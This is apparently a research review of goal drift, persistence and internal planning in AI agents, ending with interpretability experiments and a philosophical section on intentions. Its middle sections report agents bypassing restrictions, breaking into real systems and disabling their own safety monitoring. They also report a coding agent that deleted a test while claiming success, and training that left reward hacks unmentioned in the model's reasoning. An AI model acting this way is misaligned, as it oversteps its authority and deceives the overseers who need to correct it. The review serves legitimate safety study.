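If each departure from the goal makes the next more likely, a long enough task should always end in failure. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off instead. They had three open models play customers with a particular request, and compared each model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference. Calling the difference at turn $t$ the divergence $D_t$, they fitted

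$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, divergence settles around $-a/b$. It tends to fall when it is above that level and rise when it is below. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal twice.

This is weak evidence about long tasks. Random noise tends to make $b$ negative in such short series, even if the underlying quantity wanders without limit. Llama's wording also differs from GPT-4.1's from the start, so much of the divergence may be unrelated to the goal. The trading results are more relevant, and they showed drift still increasing as the temporary phases got longer.

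### What reduces drift

When an agent drifts because text is missing from its context, restoring the text is simple and works well. Chen had the scaffold copy the rules back in after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. This method requires knowing in advance which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues instead built a separate program that picks out the user's restrictions and attaches them to the summary. It kept over 90% of the restrictions, whereas ordinary compaction kept 17% on average.

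A scaffold can also keep its own record of the agent's commitments and enforce them. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports that removing this record raised an agent's rate of abandoning its plan from 0% to 100%. But without the record, the agent never saw the plan it was scored against, so it could hardly have followed it. The result also comes from a few runs of one game, and no version of the agent completed a level.

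Voroshilov tested four controls in the email task: repeating the agent's purpose at every turn, restricting its search tool, recording its permitted and actual scope, and checking each action before it happened. All four together eliminated unlawful contact in every run, and so did each one alone. The controls suit tasks whose limits someone can write down precisely. They would help less when an agent drifts into work that looks useful and breaks no rule.

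*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of drift, which it describes as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal. In one example, a search agent had to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. It identified her on its first search, then spent three more searches on the same film.

They trained a second model to watch the agent and step in. At each step it makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether to intervene, and only after a yes does it reason about what to say. To learn which moments matter, it returns to saved points in earlier runs and tries several interventions. The priority of a point $s$ is the average size of the change they make:

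$$q(s) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\left|\bar{R}_{s,j} - b_s\right|$$

Here $G$ is the number of interventions, $\bar{R}_{s,j}$ is the average result after intervention $j$, and $b_s$ is the average result if the agent carries on undisturbed. If the agent would average 40 undisturbed, and three interventions lead to average scores of 70, 50 and 40, the priority is $(30+10+0)/3$, or about 13.

On seven sets of questions, the trained supervisor raised the agent's average score from 42.7 to 49.4, with about one intervention per task. The same supervisor model raised the score by about three points when trained to write a plan at the start, and by about two when trained to check the answer at the end. An untrained supervisor that intervened during the task raised it by under two points. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor made the results worse, while the trained one raised the average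 score by about four to five points.

Shen and colleagues measured correct answers rather than drift, so some of the gain may just reflect help from a more capable model. The supervisor was newer and slightly larger than the agent it watched, and the gain rose to 17 points when the supervisor intervened as often as possible. All the supervised agents were small models from 2024 or earlier, which probably lose track of a search more easily than current models.

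## When agents run unsupervised, do they give up or push on past obstacles?

An agent that gets stuck while working alone has to decide whether to stop, try something else or push past the obstacle. Suppose the invoice agent can't download its missing package, but could copy it from a colleague's private folder that it has no permission to open. If it stops and reports the problem, it may waste a night when a short script would have done the job. If it copies the package, it may fix the bug but break a rule. In most experiments, researchers choose the obstacle. In long runs and deployed systems, agents meet obstacles that nobody planned, although the records are harder to interpret.

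### Giving up on a puzzle

Government AI institutes from several countries measured how often agents give up on security puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Two unnamed open models, labelled E and F, attempted 119 puzzles ten times each. They could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and had a tool for giving up.

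The researchers counted a repeated action if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments at least three times in a row. They counted reasoning as stagnant if two consecutive passages of it had a Jaccard similarity above 0.75:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$J$ is the number of distinct words the two passages share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Two passages with 20 distinct words each that share 18 of them score $18/22$, or about 0.82, and count as stagnant. If they share only 16, they score $16/24$, or about 0.67, and do not count as stagnant.

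| Behaviour | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions, share of all runs | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Stagnant reasoning, share of all runs | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Giving up, share of failed runs | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Reaching the token limit, share of failed runs on the harder puzzles | About 81% | 19% |

Model F's reasoning often failed, and the model then repeated itself and gave up. Seah and colleagues think the repetition often triggered the decision to give up. They infer this from the order of events, but a hard puzzle could cause both. Repetition alone can't be enough to make an agent stop, since Model E repeated itself more than twice as often and rarely gave up.

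The two measures also count some behaviour that isn't persistence. In one example of stagnant reasoning, Model E wrote the same request to stop in two consecutive turns because the run kept going. In an example of a repeated action, an agent entered the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. That might be ordinary progress through a text game, because the definition counts repeated calls regardless of what they returned. Under Chen and colleagues' stricter definition, the repeated command would be a loop only if the result was the same each time.

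Model E gained little from its persistence. Doubling its token limit to 5 million had almost no effect on its success rate, and both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Getting Model F to persist more didn't help either. A prompt to reason in more detail reduced the share of failed runs in which it gave up to between 30% and 33%, but its success rate on the easier puzzles went from 56.5% to 55.6%.

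Yet Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles in some attempts but not in others. Starting again may therefore be better than carrying on or giving up for good, at least when a new attempt takes few resources.

Agents also gave up in some runs because of problems with the test machine. A keyword search found signs of such problems, such as timeouts or unavailable files, in 40% of Model F's failed runs on the easier puzzles and 13% of Model E's. The researchers say these puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but stopping because a file won't download is more excusable than stopping for lack of ideas.

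### Running a vending machine

Unlike a puzzle, which has a clear end, a business can go wrong slowly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. The agents had to order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each task was easy, but a run could take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than the initial $500.

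Every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders, or became absorbed in a side issue, and they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its stock had arrived when it was still on the way, failed to fill the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. The agent gave up on the goal because of a mistaken belief about one delivery that it could have corrected by waiting and checking again.

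The breakdowns had no clear link to when the context filled up, so a full context doesn't seem to cause immediate collapse. Lost information could still be a cause, because once the context was full, the agent saw only the most recent part of its history and could have needed a missing detail weeks later.

Newer models can keep such a business going. In Vending-Bench 2, agents start with $500 and are scored on their bank balance after a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 when the test came out in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Long runs no longer have to end in collapse, but the scores don't measure how often the agents made the old mistakes and corrected them.

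### Stopping too soon without saying so

An agent can also stop trying without abandoning the task, by handing in work that needed another attempt. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, the best models met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

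One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who noticed the cause would have raised the limit and rerun the experiment. GPT-6 Astra completed the plan in the sense that the experiment ran and produced results, but the results didn't answer the question.

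Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found the same weakness in the November round. None of six models met the employee standard on any task, and in research work they tended to rely on their first attempts. This differs from perseveration, in which an agent repeats a failed action, because these agents checked too little to discover that anything had failed. Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, though, and a low score doesn't by itself show that the agent stopped too soon.

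Coding agents sometimes abandon a step and report it as done. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an agent was asked to convert a set of software tests and deleted one that it failed to convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but reported to the user that the tests had been converted. Comparing the plan with the report would not have revealed the abandoned step.

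Zhang studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Agents made severe attempts to evade monitoring in a similar share. In some sessions, agents added code to the main version of a project without authorisation or falsely said that a reviewing agent had approved it.

### Working around a restriction

Users often want an agent to find another way when it meets an obstacle. In the joint testing exercise, the institutes removed one of the agents' programming tools while the prompt still listed it as available. The agents usually did the same work with another tool, which the researchers treated as a sign of adaptability. The missing tool was only an obstacle because nobody had forbidden the work, whereas a restriction means someone has decided that the agent shouldn't use a particular approach.

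Agents have also worked around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or payment, or got around the limits of its web-reading tool. In most cases, Claude found a way past a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier.

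Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of those earlier incidents. Claude models were given exercises and told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic found that the models never departed from their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop.

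Anthropic also edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. This is stronger evidence than the incident alone, because it shows that the model's behaviour did not depend only on mistaking the real world for a simulation. But it is only one transcript, and the history before the edit may have made the model more likely to continue as it had begun.

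OpenAI has had similar problems. In July 2026, agents it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI identified persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four contributing patterns. Another was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

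### How much can these cases show?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests and better monitoring before restoring limited use. Part of the explanation it gives is that an agent that keeps working has more opportunities to do something unwanted. A longer run can therefore be more dangerous even if the agent's behaviour at each step is no worse. If the chance of an unwanted action were 0.1% at each step, and the steps were independent, at least one would occur in about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs.

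But published incidents are a poor guide to how often these things happen, because companies look for striking cases and choose which to report. Even a full count is useful only if we also know how many runs gave the agent an opportunity. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Most of those runs probably offered no chance to break into a real system, so four in 481 million probably understates how often Claude would do so when it could. Zhang's 2% may similarly include many sessions in which the agent had no reason to overstate its success. If it had a reason in only one session in ten, the rate in those sessions would be about 20%.

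Incidents also lack a comparison group. If an agent writes a plan and then works around a restriction, its record can't show what it would have done without the plan, or with a clearer warning. Researchers can recover some of this information by editing the transcript and rerunning the model from the edited point, as Anthropic did.

Controlled tests have the opposite weakness, since an agent may treat a test differently from real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose improved its results, and telling it a false purpose worsened them. For example, an agent that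 thinks it is being graded on its hacking skill might ignore a warning it would respect in real use.

This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's experience in July, because tests can overstate the failures they are designed to find and miss others. The comparison also depends on how closely the tests matched real use. If the restrictions in real use were easier to understand or hindered agents less, agents would have done better there for that reason alone.

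### A plan, a goal or a habit of finishing?

Commitment to a plan explains little of this behaviour. Bratman would expect a committed agent to look for another way to carry out a blocked step, so a workaround is consistent with having an intention. But he would also expect the agent's other commitments to rule out some options, including any that break the user's rules. The agents that got past restrictions kept their goal and changed their method, with too little regard for those limits. Model E's repetition looks more like attachment to one approach, but its reasoning also stagnated, so it could equally have failed to think of another.

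The four cybersecurity incidents are better examples of agents pursuing a goal by any available plan, since the models kept working on the assigned exercise. The deleted software test is a poor example, because deleting the test did not convert it, though it let the agent finish with a report that looked complete.

Training that rewards completion could explain both, because a model that is rewarded for finishing but not for honestly reporting that it is stuck may learn to get past restrictions and to make unfinished work look finished. Goal pursuit could itself result from such training, so the two explanations aren't strict alternatives. But training evidently doesn't make every model persist, since Model F often gave up and Claude sometimes tried to stop. A direct test would compare models whose training differed only in whether it rewarded stopping honestly. The incident reports don't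 provide this test, because they cover finished models that differ in many other ways.

The companies' explanations leave some of the behaviour unexplained. OpenAI said the weakening of its monitoring could be "benign" over-persistence, but also that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence might lead an agent to remove monitoring that got in its way, but it doesn't explain why the agent would later deny doing so, unless the record of its actions was no longer in its context.

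Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for break-ins that severe. But some of the milder cases it reported a month later came from internal use, so the tendency to get past a restriction may not depend on being told to attack.

Neither company relies on the model alone to stop when it should. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

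## Is there a plan inside the model, or only in its text?

An agent's transcript records what it wrote and did, but not whether the writing led to the action. Suppose the invoice agent writes "I should reproduce the bug before touching the date code" and then writes a test. The sentence may have caused the test, or the model may have been going to write it anyway. The model could also be following a plan it hasn't written down. Researchers edit the text to see whether the agent then acts differently. To look for an unwritten plan, they have to examine and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its context.

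### Editing the reasoning text

The usual experiment stops an agent partway through its reasoning, changes a step and lets the agent continue. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes this formally. Let $q$ be the task, $s_1$ to $s_n$ the steps of the agent's reasoning, and $f$ the process that leads from these to an answer. Replacing step $k$ with a contradictory step $s'_k$ gives the answer

$$a^* = f(q, \{s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}, s'_k, s^*_{k+1}, \dots, s^*_n\})$$

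where the starred steps are the ones the agent writes after the change. For the invoice agent, $s'_k$ might be "I should patch the date code straight away". If the agent still writes a test first, the original sentence probably mattered little. One rerun isn't enough, though, because a model can act differently each time from the same starting point. A fair comparison needs many reruns with the edit and many without.

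*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports two such experiments on an agent that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned and chose one of four moves.

In the first experiment, the researchers took the prompt from one decision, attached the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and made the model choose immediately. The model gave the move that reasoning had led to an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning they attached. The move it had originally made from the prompt's position got only 13% to 17%. Even the first tenth of the reasoning had this effect.

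The correct grid was in the context the whole time, so the borrowed text outweighed it. But the model may not have been following a plan in that text. Reasoning about a grid often starts by working out where everything is, so the model may have taken a wrong position from the borrowed text and then picked a sensible move for that position.

In the second experiment, the researchers added one sentence at each of 240 points in the agent's reasoning, asserting that the model's second-choice move was correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which the agent had eventually made a different move.

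| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the edit | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Under 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the content of the added sentence mattered. However, the non-neutral sentence stated the answer outright, and the model had to choose immediately. An agent that could keep reasoning might check the claim against the grid and reject it. The resistance at high probabilities looks a little like commitment, but one sentence may have been too little to outweigh the long passage of its own reasoning that the model usually had in context by then.

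Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning is harder to interpret than adding one, because the model may write the same thing again. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore resamples the rest of the reasoning until the idea stays out, then measures how much the result changes. In scenarios where a model acting as an agent may resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on whether it did, even though a reader of the transcript would naturally take them for the motive.

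The same researchers found that a hint in the prompt could change a model's answer without the model mentioning the hint in its reasoning. The hint slightly influenced many sentences, and its effect persisted even when the researchers removed it partway through. Text can therefore steer a model towards an answer even when no single sentence gives the reason.

The grid-world and blackmail results are compatible if models use only some of what they write. A sentence naming the next move is easy to act on, while a sentence about motives may only explain an action the model would have taken anyway. Models also seem to follow some plans and not others. Paglieri and colleagues' trained agent followed plans that people wrote for it, but Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching them even when its plan put the patch first.

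### When the text changes and the behaviour doesn't

Training can also make a model's written reasoning diverge from its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised the model's reasoning text. The problem behaviour was reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score. By the end of training, words associated with hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions were 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

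As a rough calculation, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would fall only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking vocabulary would therefore come from the model discussing its hacks more briefly or in different words, rather than from not mentioning them.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The model could evidently take a shortcut without first writing that it would. The shortcut may have been a habit, triggered by a familiar kind of problem and carried out at once, rather than part of a secret plan.

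*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's figures and points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models control their reasoning text. A model with this ability could leave a plan out of its reasoning text if training or a prompt led it to.

A penalty can have a similar effect without targeting the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks that they could hack. In runs that included a common penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, the model learned to hack while writing reasoning about really solving the problem. Perhaps changing a few lines of the solution incurred a smaller penalty than changing pages of reasoning.

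Reasoning text may also become less informative because models do more of their work outside it. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the sequential reasoning typical of most reasoning models. Editing such a model's text would still show what effect the text has, but more of the process could be hidden.

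### Reading a choice before the model writes it

The grid-world agent is a small example of a choice that exists before it appears in the text. In 753 decisions, the researchers could find both the point where the agent's preferred move settled and the point where it committed to a move in its text. The preference settled first in 99.87% of those decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

However, the researchers found the preference by interrupting the model and making it choose a single move, which is hardly a plan. The text up to that point may also have already made one move the obvious choice.

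To look further ahead, researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as a word the model will write several words later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe can predict a word the model hasn't planned. A model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan, yet a probe could easily predict its later numbers. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

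Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what an internal representation does. For an input of $n$ tokens, the model must have a representation of some later token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$. The word must come later than the very next token.
- *Backward planning.* The representation also causes the model to output a context that suits $t$. The model works back from where it is going to what has to come first.

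When a model reads "Texas" in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning. But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation probably did not affect the words before "Austin".

The second condition resembles Bratman's point that intentions lead to further steps, since a model that plans to write a certain word should prepare the sentence for it.

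### How a model arrives at "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's main example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A good continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to write "an" before "accountant". It can choose the right article reliably only if the later word has already influenced that choice.

The five Qwen-3 models tested ranged in size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). All five usually got the article right when it was "a", the more common one in English. A model can do this without looking ahead by always writing "a", as the two smallest did. Accuracy on "an" improved with size across the 4B and 8B models, and the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time.

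To find out why, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate model trained to imitate one component of a language model using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea. When the 14B model read the sentence about financial records, features for "accountant" became active. These features activated others for choosing between "a" and "an", which made "an" more likely.

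They then changed the features to test whether these affected the model's output. In examples where a model had succeeded, setting the features for the planned word to zero made it worse at producing "an". In examples where it had failed, multiplying the features by five made it much better. The 4B and 8B models improved too, so they seem to have had part of the mechanism already. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a".

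The improvement is stronger evidence than the damage. Setting randomly chosen features to zero sometimes harmed performance too, but multiplying random features never improved it.

One other way to explain the result without planning is that the "accountant" features favour the word "an" directly, with no intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effects became much weaker, and increasing the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. The planned word must therefore influence the article largely through other features.

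The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for a second task, in which the model should continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The 14B model again relied on features for the planned number to choose the verb. Models smaller than 14B could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so bad arithmetic doesn't explain their mistakes. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles *el* and *la*, gave less clear results.

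Model size seems to affect how reliably planning happens. The smallest models rarely had any planning features active. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded, while the 14B model had many in both cases.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance, since a writer may need to shape a whole line to fit its last word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found an internal feature for "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme. Intervening on such features changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

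Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14B model rhymed its second line about 60% of the time. But when it began that line, there was usually little sign of how the line would end. In one example, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and bring forward the sound it had to match.

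In a test of forward planning, the features for the original rhyme were suppressed at the end of the first line and those for a different rhyme were strengthened. The 14B model then used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features helped cause the later word.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last words from the second lines that the model had written while influenced toward a new rhyme. If those lines had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have completed them with it more readily than it completed the original lines with it, but there was no difference. The early part of the line did change, but not in a way that prepared for the new ending.

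This may be partly because rhyming is easy. Dozens of words rhyme with "stayed", and a writer can often end an unplanned line with one of them. Planning was easier to find when a particular phrase was involved. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model began writing "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this in ordinary prose, the larger models sometimes produced the whole phrase rather than just the word.

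### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where a future rhyme has its effect. They studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes could predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the second line began, and predicted it much more accurately in the largest models. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the models store something at the line break that is specific to rhyming.

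They then tested whether the models used it. They gave a model the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and a version ending in "fear", then copied the activations from one position in the "fear" version into the same position in the "fright" version. If the activations at that position influence the rhyme, the second line should now rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line used the substituted rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer.

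| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. In its early layers the rhyme word had most of the influence, but around layer 30 of 62 this shifted to the line break. Ma and Rui traced the shift to five attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position to another. Replacing what these heads carried from the rhyme word had about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the single layer where that worked best.

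The other models kept referring back to the rhyme word itself, much as an agent rereads its plan file whenever it needs the next step. Gemma-3-27B instead computed something in advance and stored it where the next line could use it. Without the second experiment, the probe results would have suggested that all the models were planning.

Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. The result comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate in Gemma's best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui measured only whether the last word rhymed. Gemma-3-27B therefore meets the condition for forward planning in this task, but we don't know whether it prepares the rest of the line.

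### A map and a route in a grid world

The closest evidence about agents comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which compares an agent's behaviour with the information in its activations. The agent again used gpt-oss-20b to cross a grid. The researchers trained a probe to predict what was in each square, such as a wall or the goal, and used it to reconstruct the agent's internal map. The map was imprecise but useful. Even on the largest grids, the probe's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

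The agent's moves matched the best route on its internal map 82.5% of the time, and 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the internal map. Many of the agent's errors may therefore come from a wrong idea of where things are rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. But some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four moves and often two of them are equally good.

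The researchers also tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its activations all at once. A probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations just before the agent began reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activations after it had reasoned. The probe got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time before reasoning, and it was less accurate on sequences of five or more moves after reasoning. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode from the activations and later moves harder to decode.

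The 7.3% accuracy on five moves could come from information about the next move alone, even though random guessing would get all five right only 0.1% of the time. An agent moving through a grid often keeps going in the same direction. If it did so 70% of the time, a probe that found the first move in 41.5% of cases and then guessed a straight line would get all five right about 10% of the time ($0.415 \times 0.7^4$).

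*The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses a related comparison to measure whether an action makes sense given what the model represents. For a move $a$, the gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the belief about the current state $s$ that a probe reads from the activations, $T(s,a)$ is the state that the move leads to, and $g$ is how much the agent seems to value that state, judging from its choices. Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is in square A and a 30% chance that it is in square B. Moving up is worth 10 from A and 0 from B, or 7 on average. Moving right is worth 4 from A and 6 from B, or 4.6 on average. If the agent moves right, the gap is 7 − 4.6 = 2.4.

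Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probe recovered the grid less precisely. The researchers conclude that reasoning brings actions into line with beliefs without improving the beliefs. That may be right, but the estimates of what the agent values are poor. They predicted only 29.2% of its moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, when chance is 25%. Better estimates tend to make the measured gap smaller, whether or not the agent has become more consistent.

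Attempts to control the grid-world agents through their activations mostly failed. In the study of the belief-action gap, pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last dozen tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time. In the study of internal maps, changing the activations affected the agent's choice only when the researchers changed them in every layer at once.

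The agent may still use the maps and routes, since the researchers could have changed the wrong parts. But most of the grid-world evidence, like the probe results in the rhyme experiments, shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it to choose its later moves. In the same model, adding one sentence of text usually changed the move.

### From a line of verse to a day's work

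All of these plans are very short. "An accountant" is two words, Ma and Rui's rhymes came about eight tokens after the line break, and the longest route anyone tried to read was ten moves. Coding agents, by contrast, can work for hours and take thousands of steps. The mechanism that chooses "an" because "accountant" comes next may have nothing to do with what keeps an agent working on the invoices all afternoon.

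Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 used different mechanisms for choosing articles and for writing couplets. They think models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, depending on how common the task is and how much planning reduces their errors in training. That would make it harder to extrapolate than if models had one general ability to plan that grew with size.

To keep a long-lived plan in its activations, a model would have to keep forming it again from the context. Once the scaffold replaces the plan's original text with a summary, the plan will survive only if the summary leads the model back to it. This might often happen, since a summary describing a half-finished patch strongly suggests finishing it.

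The two conditions could in principle apply to an agent's work. While the invoice agent was still deciding what to test, researchers would look for a representation of the patch it was going to make. Removing this representation should stop the agent from making that patch later, and should also change the test so that it no longer focuses on the function the agent had meant to patch. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that their method could trace choices of this size, such as a model's decision to make a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find the pattern of activations that corresponds to the choice, and few large open models have the transcoders the method relies on.

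Current agents may run on models that plan further ahead than the ones in these experiments, which all date from 2025 or earlier. When a model learns by predicting existing text, it sees the correct next word regardless of what it predicted, so training penalizes it little for failing to plan. If it wrongly predicts "a", for example, it never has to finish the sentence from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes.

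## Do agents that plan in these ways have intentions?

The plans researchers have found inside models are only a few words or moves long, but that alone doesn't show that agents lack intentions. An intention might be a particular kind of internal state, or just a stable pattern in an agent's behavior. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the debate about language models to deep disagreements of this kind about language and cognition. Experiments can show whether an agent has such a state or pattern, but they can't settle which of these the word "intention" requires.

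### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that to have beliefs, desires and intentions, a system needs internal states that represent the world and robust dispositions to act in ways that promote its goals. They conclude that language models have the representations, but that the evidence on whether they have the dispositions is inconclusive.

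Some of their evidence for representations comes from Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without a board or the rules. Probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares from its activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well after an opening move that none of its training games used, so it hadn't just memorised games.

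Some of the evidence on dispositions comes from coding agents, which divide a task into subgoals, test their work and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to follow its current plan. However, a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute a single goal to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have intentions.

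They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that a model asked for poetry one day and a game of chess the next is two agents with different aims. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it says varies because it doesn't always say what it believes.

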